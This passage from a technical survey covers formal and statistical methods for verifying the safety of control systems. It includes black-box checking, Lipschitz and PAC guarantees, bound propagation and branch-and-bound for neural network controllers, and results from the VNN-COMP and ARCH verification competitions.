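Partial knowledge of the system can reduce the number of tests needed. Elkind and colleagues show that if the tester can query each hidden component separately, the number of tests does not depend on the size of the known components. If the tester can only run the whole system, the known components can limit which sequences reach the hidden one. In the worst case, the number of tests then grows exponentially with the number of possible inputs as well as with the number of hidden states.

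### What can take the place of the internals

A proof therefore requires a premise that covers the inputs nobody has queried. This premise usually comes from the controller's weights or code, but a proof does not always require these internals. The premise can also come from rounding, a bound on the number of states, or a limit on how fast the command can change between neighbouring inputs. A verifier can also make a weaker claim, such as a statistical guarantee that failures are rare, or prove that a safety layer prevents harm whatever the policy commands.

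The methods differ in where this premise comes from:

| Method | Plant | Controller | What covers the unqueried inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking with cells | Equations | Formula, or bounds on the command in each cell | The formula or bounds |
| Flowpipes | Equations, guards and resets | Formula, or bounds on the command | The formula or bounds |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations | Only the limits on its commands | Nothing: the method shows that safe commands exist, not that the controller chooses them |
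| Barrier certificates | Equations | Formula, or bounds on the command throughout the invariant set | The formula or bounds |
| Differential dynamic logic | Equations, which may contain symbols instead of numbers | Program, or a test that every command must pass | The program, or a guarantee that every command passes |
| Running every rounded input | Equations | Queries | Rounding in the deployed system, and no memory |
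| Black-box checking | Queries, if it is part of the hidden system | Queries | A bound on the number of states, deterministic behaviour and a reliable reset |
| Grey-box checking | Automata for the known components | Queries to the hidden components | The same assumptions, for the hidden components only |
| Random simulation | A simulator | Queries | Nothing: the method can falsify but not verify |

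Queries alone cannot establish the premise either. A combination lock with a longer code could have passed every test the controller has passed so far, so the tests put no upper limit on the controller's number of states. They also cannot establish a limit on how fast the command changes, because the controller with the hidden dip violates any such limit if the sides of the dip are steep enough.

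Some premises can be established without the supplier's cooperation. An engineer who buys a controller whose internals are hidden can put a rounding layer in front of it, reset it before every call, and run it on every rounded input. The proof then depends on the reset clearing the controller's memory. A bound on the number of states usually has to come from someone who has read the code or knows how much memory the device contains. A bound based on memory size may be far too loose to use, since one kilobyte allows 2^8192 states.

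## What queries can guarantee when assumptions are added

The guarantees a verifier can get from queries depend on what it can assume about the inputs it hasn't tested. If it has a bound on how fast a hidden component's output can change, a finite number of queries can prove safety. If the only information is how engineers sampled their test runs, it can bound the probability of a failure. Without any assumptions, it can still search for failures.

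### A known limit on sensitivity

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the hidden policy in the running example has Lipschitz constant 1. The verifier queries it once, at x = 1.5, and receives −1.5. Every initial state is within 0.5 of 1.5, so the command is at least −2 for all of them. The next state, x + 0.5u, is then at least 0, so this one query shows that the first step cannot reach the unsafe states at −0.5 and below from any of the infinitely many initial states.

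With a constant of 100, the same answer guarantees only that the command is at least −51.5, which is useless. The queries must be close enough that the command cannot drop to a dangerous value between them. At x = 1 the policy commands −1 and dangerous commands start at −3, so a query rules out danger only within about 0.02 of that point. Twenty-six evenly spaced queries are just enough to cover the interval from 1 to 2. The margin is wider near x = 2, so a verifier that spaces its queries farther apart there needs only 21.

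These queries cover one step. For a proof over unlimited time, the verifier can show that every state between −0.4 and 2 leads to a state in that interval, which takes 303 evenly spaced queries. The number of queries depends far more on the number of inputs than on the number of steps. With 26 queries along each axis, a policy with 12 inputs would need 26^12, or about 10^17, queries. At a billion queries a second, that would take three years.

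Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, reduce the number by querying densely only where the proof is difficult. Their black box is the whole closed loop, which returns the state's rate of change at any state they choose. They look for a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease along every trajectory. If a query at state s returns the rate of change y, then V changes at a nearby state x at a rate of at most

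∇V(x)·y + ‖∇V(x)‖ L ‖x − s‖,

where ∇V(x) is the gradient, the list of V's slopes at x. If this number is negative, V decreases at x even though nobody has queried x. The method works as follows:

1. Join the queried states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, that cover the region of interest.
2. Ask a solver whether any triangle contains a state where none of the corners gives a negative bound.
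3. If there is such a state, query the system there. If V does not decrease there, reject V and fit a new one. Otherwise, use the new state to form smaller triangles and repeat.

For a two-dimensional oscillator, this method needed fewer than 500 samples, whereas an earlier method had used 9 million evenly spaced ones. It also succeeded on a path-following vehicle with a neural controller, using 9,825 samples. It failed on a pendulum whose neural controller reacts so sharply that the Lipschitz constant is around 10,000. After 78,182 samples, the triangles had shrunk below the tool's size limit, and the tool stopped. A verifier with access to the equations confirmed that the function V was valid.

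Larger regions can also require many more samples. One three-dimensional system took 2,589 samples for a region of radius 1 and 44,415 for radius 5, and the tool did not finish within four hours for radius 10. The method also requires a tester who can start the system in any state, which is easy in many simulators but can be costly or impossible with a physical machine.

### Where a trustworthy constant comes from

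Hsieh and colleagues assume that someone supplies the constant, and suggest adding methods that estimate it from samples. However, samples alone cannot establish an upper limit on the constant. Queries that miss the hidden dip from the earlier example give an estimate of 1, while the true constant is at least 8,000. An estimate can therefore support a proof only with a further assumption about how the slopes vary between samples.

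If the verifier knew that the constant was at most 10,000, about 2,500 evenly spaced queries would be enough to rule out a dangerous dip on the first step. With a single input, the difficulty is therefore knowing that this bound holds, not making enough queries.

A supplier who wants to keep the weights secret can compute a bound from them and disclose only the bound. The verifier must then trust the supplier, or an auditor who has seen the weights. An engineer can also enforce a limit without the supplier's help by querying the policy on a grid, storing the answers, and deploying a table that interpolates between them. The engineer can compute the table's constant from the stored answers. But the proof then covers the table instead of the original policy, and a table is practical only when the policy has few inputs.

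### Monotone systems

A system is *monotone* if raising any variable of the starting state never lowers any variable later on. Two simulations are then enough for a whole box of initial states, even with 12 variables. One starts from the corner where every variable has its lowest value and the other from the corner where every variable has its highest, and all other trajectories from the box stay between them. In the running example, runs from 1 and 2 reach 0.5 and 1 after one step, which are the exact ends of the reachable set.

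The same method can cover disturbances. An unheated house is monotone, because neither a warmer start nor warmer weather ever makes it colder later. One run with the lowest outdoor temperatures and one with the highest therefore bound all the others. Adding a thermostat removes this property, because the heater comes on in a room at 18 degrees but can stay off in one at 20, so the colder room may soon be the warmer one.

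The running example is monotone only if the command never falls by more than 2 when x rises by 1. The policy with the hidden dip violates this condition, but the runs from 1 and 2 would not reveal it. Two crossing trajectories can disprove monotonicity, but no finite number of runs can prove it. Like the Lipschitz constant, the monotonicity assumption has to come from physics or from someone who has seen the policy.

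### Known switching, unknown dynamics

In many vehicles, the code that decides when to switch modes is short and readable, but the motion within each mode is described only by a complicated simulator. *DryVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents a grey-box method and a tool of the same name for this situation. The tool reads the possible switches and their timing from a graph and treats the simulator as a black box.

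The tool uses a bound on how fast nearby trajectories separate. If two trajectories in the same mode start a distance d apart, their distance at time t must be at most

d · K · e^(γt)

for some constants K and γ. In the continuous running example without the disturbance, dx/dt = −x, this holds with K = 1 and γ = −1. A single simulation from 1.5 then gives the flowpipe 1.5e^(−t) ± 0.5e^(−t), which is exactly the reachable set from the initial states between 1 and 2.

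For a complicated simulator nobody knows K and γ, so the tool learns them:

1. Simulate the mode from random starting states. For each pair of trajectories and each recorded time, compute the logarithm of the factor by which their distance has grown.
2. Plot these values against time and find a straight line, γt + ln K, that has no point above it and is as low as possible at the time horizon.
3. Run further simulations and widen each into a flowpipe using the learned bound. Where the flowpipe overlaps the time window for a switch, use that part as the initial set for the next mode.
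4. If the result is inconclusive, split the initial set or the time windows and repeat.

Fan and colleagues checked the learned bounds on 1,000 new simulations for each mode. With more than 10 training runs, a bound was correct at 96% of the points, and with more than 20, at over 99.9%. The tool then analysed eight automotive problems on a laptop in 21 to 217 seconds each. The problems included overtaking, merging, an automatic transmission and an engine that must keep its air-fuel ratio within narrow limits.

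In a simplified overtaking problem, the rear car started at a position between 0 and 2. The tool returned "safe" when the front car started between 15 and 17, but found a run in which the cars came too close when the front car started between 30 and 40. For the engine, the states after one switching cycle lay within the range of states before it, so the result held for any number of cycles. Fixed points played the same role in earlier proofs.

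Fan and colleagues prove that DryVR is sound if the learned K and γ are correct for every trajectory, but a bound that holds at only 99.9% of the test points does not meet that condition. In *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object that Fan and colleagues do not work out what such an imperfect bound implies for safety. The objection is fair, since the few trajectories that break the bound may be the ones that end in a collision. A "safe" result from DryVR is therefore weaker than verification. The method also suits a hidden plant or low-level controller better than a policy that decides when to switch, because the graph that the method needs would then be missing.

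### A known distribution of test runs

Suppose engineers draw the starting state and disturbances for each of N runs independently from the same distribution, and no run fails. If a run fails with probability p, the chance that all N runs succeed is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/N.

The number of runs needed depends only on how rare the failures have to be, not on the policy's size or number of inputs, which makes this calculation attractive for large networks. Ten thousand clean runs give a bound of 0.03%, while a bound of 10^−9 takes about 3 billion. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would need 35 days to finish 3 billion, and hour-long test drives would add up to more than 300,000 years of driving.

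The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that the policy is safe. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) explains confidence in this way. If someone repeated the procedure many times with new data, it would give a wrong bound in at most 5% of the repetitions.

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about the next run instead of a failure rate. Suppose engineers record the smallest distance between two cars in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its smallest distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of falling below the fifth-smallest recorded distance. Engineers can rank a trajectory predictor's errors in the same way to draw a band around the next predicted trajectory.

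The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have drawn and all the conditions the next run might meet. It is not guaranteed to hold for wet roads alone or for the next thousand runs taken together.

### Certificates fitted to samples

Engineers may want a barrier certificate or a model of the trajectory, not just a failure rate. If they fit it to samples, it will naturally match those samples, and the question is how well it matches everything else. *Scenario optimisation* answers this for convex problems that have infinitely many constraints, such as one for every state. It draws K constraints at random and solves the problem with only those. If the problem has m unknowns, then with confidence 1 − β the solution violates at most a share ε of all the constraints, where

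ε = (2/K)(ln(1/β) + m).

Results of this form are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β, and "approximately" to the share ε. The term m accounts for fitting, because engineers need more samples when they adjust more numbers. DryVR's formula for the number of samples has no such term, although the tool fits both K and γ, so the formula probably understates how many are needed.

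Xue and colleagues applied scenario optimisation to an oscillator that runs for ten seconds from one starting state and should stay below 3. They observed it at 10,811 random times and fitted a polynomial that came within 0.33 of every observation. Everything within 0.33 of the polynomial is below 3, so, with confidence 1 − 10^−20, the oscillator spends at most 0.1 seconds of the run at 3 or above. This does not prove that the oscillator always stays below 3, and a guarantee of this kind would not rule out a collision, which can happen within a tenth of a second. Xue and colleagues suggest such guarantees for systems that tolerate brief violations, such as a solar-powered vehicle that passes through shade.

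The guarantee was also much weaker than the observed result, since the trajectory stayed inside the band at all of the roughly one million times checked. Covering a range of starting states weakened it further. With 125 starting states and 207 times, the guarantee was that at least half of the starting states lead to trajectories that stay inside a band at least 70% of the time.

Salamati and colleagues use scenario optimisation to find barrier certificates for systems with random disturbances. They use sampled pairs of a state and its successor instead of the system's equations. The certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial states and at least λ on the unsafe states, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most (1 + cH)/λ. For example, with λ = 100 and c = 0.01, it is at most 2%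 over 100 steps.

The condition on the average rise must hold at every state, including those nobody sampled. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, point out that data-driven methods for many steps typically require a Lipschitz constant or similarly strong knowledge. They do without one and certify a single step. Their guarantee has three parts:

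- With confidence 1 − δ over the sampled data,
- at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set
- have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of still being in the safe set one step later.

Wu and colleagues propose applying this guarantee again at each step while the system runs. The weakness is that α₁ measures a share of the safe set's volume, and a controlled system visits some parts of that volume more often than others. If the safe set in the running example is the interval from −0.4 to 2, the states between −0.01 and 0.01 make up less than 1% of it. A certificate with α₁ = 1% therefore allows the policy to fail at all of those states, even though every trajectory reaches that range within eight steps.

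Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover every trajectory. They correctly argue that whether a state is safe does not depend on how often the system visits it, but the risk to a passenger depends on both.

The table compares what engineers could claim after 10,000 independent samples without a failure.

| Method | Claim | What varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | With 95% confidence, a run fails with probability at most 0.03% | The 10,000 runs |
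| Scenario optimisation with eight unknowns | With 95% confidence, the fitted solution satisfies at least 99.78% of the constraints | The 10,000 sampled constraints |
| Conformal prediction | The next run has a smaller safety margin than all 10,000 with probability at most 0.01% | The 10,000 runs and the next run together |

### When the distribution changes

All three claims assume that conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. If no scenario is more than 100 times as likely in use as in the tests, a failure probability of at most 0.03% under test conditions is at most 3% in use. If the tests left out a scenario, they provide no bound on failures in it.

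The policy itself can change which situations the system encounters. A retrained policy may lead the system into states that the old version rarely visited, so engineers have to sample new runs for it. Other drivers may also behave differently around an automated car than they did in the recorded traffic.

The chance of error also grows when engineers draw several conclusions from their data. If they make 20 claims, each with 95% confidence, about one could be wrong. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they can allow each claim an error probability of only 0.25%. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier data-driven method for reusing the same confidence parameter at several stages without dividing it among them.

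### Searching for failures

Falsification needs none of these premises. Many tools search by minimising the robustness score, which they compute from the temporal-logic formula. Each comparison in the formula becomes a margin, such as the vertical distance minus 100 feet. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

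For the aircraft requirement introduced earlier, the robustness at each moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, and a run's robustness is the smallest of these values. If the smallest value occurs when the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically, the run has a robustness of 60. A run with a robustness of 10 comes closer to a violation, and a negative robustness means that the aircraft entered the forbidden zone.

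The tool describes each run by a few numbers, such as starting positions and the times at which the intruder turns. It changes these numbers, simulates again and keeps the changes that lower robustness. This works well if danger builds up gradually, which it doesn't in the hidden dip example.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) instead trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour through trial and reward. One of the three simulated ships carries the collision-avoidance system under test, and the adversary steers the other two by adding waypoints to their routes. The ships' components run as compiled programs that expose only inputs and outputs, so suppliers can combine their models without revealing the algorithms.

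The adversary observes the ships' positions, speeds and headings, along with the tested ship's rudder and throttle commands. It cannot observe the full state of the simulation, so its network keeps a memory of earlier observations. The reward encourages interception but penalizes abrupt changes of course, because otherwise the search might find only collisions that no real crew would cause.

The tested system has a known weakness. It responds only to the ship with the highest risk score, by reducing the throttle to half and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained adversary worked across different encounters and that they could also make it effective against another version of the system. These results are a useful check of the method but weaker evidence that the search would expose a flaw nobody suspected.

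### Estimating the probability of rare failures

A falsifier searches for failures, so the share of its runs that fail does not show how often failures happen in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Engineers draw disturbances from a distribution Q that makes failures common, then weight each failure by P/Q, the ratio of its probability density under the real distribution P to its density under Q. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, estimates the real failure probability.

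Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a gust exceeds five standard deviations of a normal distribution, which happens about once in 3.5 million flights. Ordinary simulation would take about 350 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10%. If engineers instead centre the sampling distribution at five standard deviations, about half the runs end in a crash, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

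The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If an equally strong gust from the opposite direction also causes a crash, the true probability is twice as high. The shifted distribution would practically never produce such a gust, so the estimate would be half the true value, and engineers could not detect the mistake from the data. They can use a falsifier to find failures before they choose Q, but any type of failure it misses may also be missing from the estimate. The method also needs the real distribution P, since an error in P makes the weights wrong.

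### Deciding without a proof

Defenders of these methods can reply that whether a system goes into service often depends on statistical evidence. Sitorus and colleagues use Corso and colleagues' definition, under which engineers deem a system safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated failure probability stays below an acceptable threshold. They generated their initial encounters with a tool that Det Norske Veritas, which certifies ships, developed for testing automatic collision avoidance. Tests can also run the actual software, including parts that nobody has managed to model.

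Testing alone can be enough when the acceptable failure rate is high enough to check by testing and the tests resemble real use. A warehouse robot that may drop one box in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure. For a collision-avoidance system that may fail only once in a billion encounters, the same 30,000 runs give an upper bound on the failure rate that is 100,000 times too high. Engineers can reach the required bound with 3 billion failure-free runs, a justified assumption about the policy, or access to its internals.

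## Verifying a neural controller whose weights are available

A verifier that can read a policy's weights does not need to assume how the policy behaves on untested inputs. The weights determine the command for every state, so the remaining problem is computational.

### A network as a formula

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies ReLU to each result, so the whole network is a formula made of additions, multiplications by constants and maximums with zero. For the cruise-control network, the formula contains 100 maximums.

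Random queries can easily miss the controller's hidden dip, which is produced by four neurons. Each of these neurons switches on at one particular state, which a verifier can calculate from the weights. Those four states divide the interval from 1 to 2 into five pieces. On each piece the command is a straight line in x, so its lowest value is at one of the ends. The verifier therefore has to evaluate only six states, the four switching states and the two ends of the interval, to find the dangerous command of −6.

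The weights can also be used to compute a limit on the controller's sensitivity, which queries could not establish. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and the product of these factors bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. In the two-neuron controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), each layer has a factor of √2, so the bound is 2, but the true constant is 1. With many layers the product is often far too large to be useful, so tools bound the output more directly.

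### Bound propagation

A network with several inputs and a few hundred neurons can have far too many linear pieces to list. *Bound propagation* avoids listing them by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines.

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 2. ReLU(z) is flat up to 0 and then rises to 2. A straight line joining its two ends never falls below it, so

ReLU(z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it gives 2/3 instead of 0. If the range of z does not cross 0, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and the tool loses no precision. Such a neuron is called *stable*, and only *unstable* neurons need the two lines. Pairs of lines can also bound sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to ReLU.

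The tool then combines the lines through the layers. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where a neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. The result is one linear function of the network's inputs that is never below the output, and another that is never above it. Over a box of inputs, a linear function is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one.

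The two-neuron controller shows how tight the result is. For states between −1 and 2, both neurons are unstable. The verifier has to bound u + x, the difference between the command and −x, which is really zero everywhere. Adding the separate ranges of u and x gives only −3 to 3. With the lines, the upper bound is

u + x ≤ (2 − x)/3 − αx + x = 2/3 + (2/3 − α)x.

With α = 0 the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 2, and with α = 1 it reaches 1 at x = −1. With α = 2/3 the x terms cancel and the bound is 2/3 for every x. The same calculation gives a lower bound of −2/3. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes, adjusting α for every unstable neuron at once. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if a poor search makes it looser than necessary.

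Even the best slopes are not enough here. In the continuous running example, a proof can be completed if the command is known to be within 0.3 of −x, but not if it is only known to be within 0.5, so a bound of 2/3 would leave the verdict at "unknown".

### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the states at 0 removes the error completely, because both neurons are then stable on each half and u + x is exactly 0. *Branch-and-bound* automates such splits:

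1. Compute bounds over the whole input set. If they prove the requirement, return "verified".
2. Search for a violation, for example by following the network's gradient from random starting points. If one turns up, return "falsified".
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two. Either cut the range of one input, or pick an unstable neuron and treat the cases "on" and "off" separately.
4. Repeat for each part. When bounds prove the requirement on every part, return "verified".

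Cutting an input's range leaves two boxes, which suit the bounding step. Fixing a neuron deep inside the network is harder to handle, because the inputs that switch it on rarely form a box. α,β-CROWN handles this case by adding a multiple of the neuron's condition to the bound, with a sign that keeps the bound valid for every input that meets the condition. A well-chosen multiple makes the bound tighter. The "β" in the tool's name refers to this method.

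For a ReLU network with a linear requirement, the procedure can always finish in principle, because the network is linear once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off. A network with k unstable neurons splits into up to 2^k linear parts, so the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed a 500-neuron controller that steers a simple vehicle and found only seven unstable neurons in their first pass, which have 128 on-off combinations, compared with about 10^150 for all 500.

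Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark containing networks that a program has rewritten to have more unstable neurons but the same outputs. The question and the correct answer stay the same, but a verifier has more work to do.

### From Reluplex to current tools

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early tool for proving properties of ReLU networks, in 2017. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A violation is easy to check once someone has it, but finding one can be as hard as any satisfiability puzzle, in which the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or c" becomes

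1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such terms, so a tool that could quickly decide whether the sum ever reaches the number of clauses would solve the puzzle. The yearly contest for network verifiers includes 100 puzzles in this form, half of them solvable, because the organisers know the right answers and can catch tools that get them wrong.

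Reluplex's test case was the unmanned-aircraft variant of ACAS X, which uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Reluplex's running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The contest still uses the same 186 questions, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading tools had converged on combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 requirements and finding violations of 1,182. A baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for violations and then applies bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 requirements. It returned results for fewer benchmarks, so splitting explains only part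 of the difference in proofs.

The 94% figure is for questions that the participants proposed and voted for, many of which have been in the contest for years. It does not mean that a verifier will settle 94% of the questions an engineer might ask.

The contest also allows a direct comparison between using a network's weights and ignoring them. SobolBox, one of the entrants, treats every network as a black box. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a requirement holds if all the outputs it found stay within the limit. Its developer describes these positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 the organisers counted 55 incorrect results for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT, two for CORA, and none for the other four tools.

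White-box tools can also give wrong results because they contain bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 answers. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers do not yet require tools to produce proofs, as KeYmaera X does, that a small independent program could check, but they name this as a long-term goal.

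Rounding also makes the deployed network differ from the formula. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a requirement on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded differently. Similarly, rounding can push the real output slightly past a bound that was proved for exact real numbers. The tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, and a safety margin larger than the rounding error also deals with the problem.

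### Closing the loop

All these contest results concern a network alone. To prove a closed loop safe, a verifier has to combine the network with the plant. The most obvious method, which works badly, is to compute the range of commands for the current set of states, pass that range to the plant, compute the next set of states and repeat.

In the discrete running example, tracking only ranges gives [0, 1.5] and then [−0.75, 1.5], which contains unsafe states, so the verifier returns "unknown". The width of the computed set grows by half at every step, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, while the width of the real set halves. After ten steps the computed set is about 58 wide and the real one about 0.001.

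The error comes from combining x = 1 with u = −2, a command that the policy gives only at x = 2. Researchers call this the *dependency problem*. A better analysis of the network would not have helped, because the range of commands was already exact. If the verifier keeps the formula u = −x, it gets the exact sets, [0.5, 1] and then [0.25, 0.5].

Verification therefore requires the relation between state and command, but that relation can be approximate. Suppose the only information available is that u lies within 0.1 of −x. Each step then adds an error of at most 0.05 and halves the errors from earlier steps, so the total never exceeds 0.1. Verification using only the range of u failed at the second step, even though that range was exact.

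Splitting only the initial states has limited benefit. If the verifier cuts the interval from 1 to 2 into ten pieces and uses only ranges, each computed set starts a tenth as wide but still grows by half per step, and all ten reach the unsafe states at the sixth step. The earlier proof with cells worked because it sorted the states back into small cells after every step, but this takes too many cells when there are many state variables.

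Akinwande and colleagues distinguish *concrete* from *symbolic* reachability. A concrete method stores a box of possible states after each step and discards the relationships between the state variables. A symbolic method expresses later states as functions of the initial state and the disturbances. The symbolic method takes more computation, so they run the concrete method first and use the symbolic one at the steps where the check fails.

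### Ways to keep state and command together

Bound propagation produces bounds that are linear in x rather than constant, so it fits well with Taylor models, which store a state as a polynomial of the initial state plus an error interval. CROWN-Reach, which uses the same bounding methods as α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds for the network and inserts them into the Taylor model of the plant. This expresses the command in terms of the same initial state as the rest of the model. The weakness of this step is that any curvature the linear bounds miss is added to the error interval.

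CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes* for both the network and the plant. In an ordinary zonotope, each generator has its own factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these factors, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, so the set can bend. CORA pushes the set through each layer of the network and then through the plant while keeping the same factors, which preserves the relation between state and command. The number of terms grows during this process, and according to Akinwande and colleagues, the computation required increases with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

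*Mixed-integer* encodings describe the network without any error. For a neuron with input z between −1 and 2 and output y, the tool introduces a variable b that must be 0 or 1 and writes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2b, y ≤ z + 1 − b.

These constraints force y = z when b is 1 and y = 0 when b is 0. An optimisation solver can then treat the whole time horizon as one problem and search for a run that violates the requirement. The cruise-control network has 100 neurons and acts 50 times in five seconds, so the encoding can require up to 5,000 binary variables. Modelling the plant adds more, because the tool must enclose its nonlinear dynamics within piecewise-linear bounds. The encoding does not work for sigmoid or tanh networks.

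CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues introduce, tries to combine the mixed-integer view of the plant with the speed of bound propagation. It works roughly as follows:

1. Enclose each nonlinear term of the plant on a grid of states, with guaranteed lower and upper values at the grid points.
2. Place one flat plane below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. Any slope is valid if the plane is shifted far enough, so the tool can tune the slopes just as α,β-CROWN tunes α.
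3. Join the planes and the network, step after step, into one graph for the whole run, and propagate linear bounds through it.
4. If the bounds are too loose, estimate which split would improve them most. The candidates are the neurons at every step and the state variables at every step, including those in the middle of the run.

When a neural network is verified together with the system it controls, the set of possible states can be split halfway through a run, which isn't possible when the network is verified alone. On two test problems, with the same limit of 96 parts, splitting halfway through made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, but took 15 to 25% more time.

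### What the tools prove about closed loops

The neural-network category of the 2026 ARCH competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The plants have between two and 12 state variables and follow differential equations, and in most of them the controller updates its command at fixed intervals. The table gives the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for three of the tools on five of the benchmarks. A time in the table means that the tool found a proof.

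| Benchmark | Hidden layers of the controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
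| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise control safe in 0.12 seconds. It models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and this difference reverses the result on a pendulum benchmark.

The vehicle's controller has more neurons than the quadrotor's but was more than 300 times easier to verify with CROWN-Reach. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller must bring it to an altitude of about 1 within five seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 parts to prove this. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers shrank each initial range to a hundredth of its width. The tools analyzed the same network, so their results differ because of how each tool represents the sets and connects the network to the plant.

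Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for another year. Its plant is linear, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement. The speed limit rises in proportion to the distance from the target, but speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state variables. The narrow margin between the spacecraft's speed and the limit probably contributes too. In one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft already moves at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so over-approximating its speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the initial speeds were halved.

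Frequent updates are another obstacle. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 updates. CORA found a proof only after shrinking each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

In the collision-avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS, the verification result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond to advice. The system consists of nine networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may be following, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The intruder is about 130 feet below, and the aircraft with the system descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The requirement covers every acceleration a pilot may choose in response to the advice, but CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed the choice in advance. When the pilot was assumed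 to always pick the middle acceleration, both tools proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, only the slowest descent is safe.

Even that last proof does not cover every pilot, because an acceleration that looks better at one moment can lead to worse advice a second later, and the tools did not check such combinations. The violations are stronger evidence, since each is a concrete run that the rules allow. But some of them were unavoidable. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second can pull up with an acceleration of at most a third of gravity. Even at that limit, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, so no advice could have met the benchmark's 100-foot requirement.

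The set of solved problems stayed essentially the same from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote parts of it. One double-pendulum proof now takes 14 minutes instead of 40.

### CLIPPER's ten out of twelve

CLIPPER did not take part in the competition, but Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from nine of the previous year's systems. It solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and two mixed-integer tools four each.

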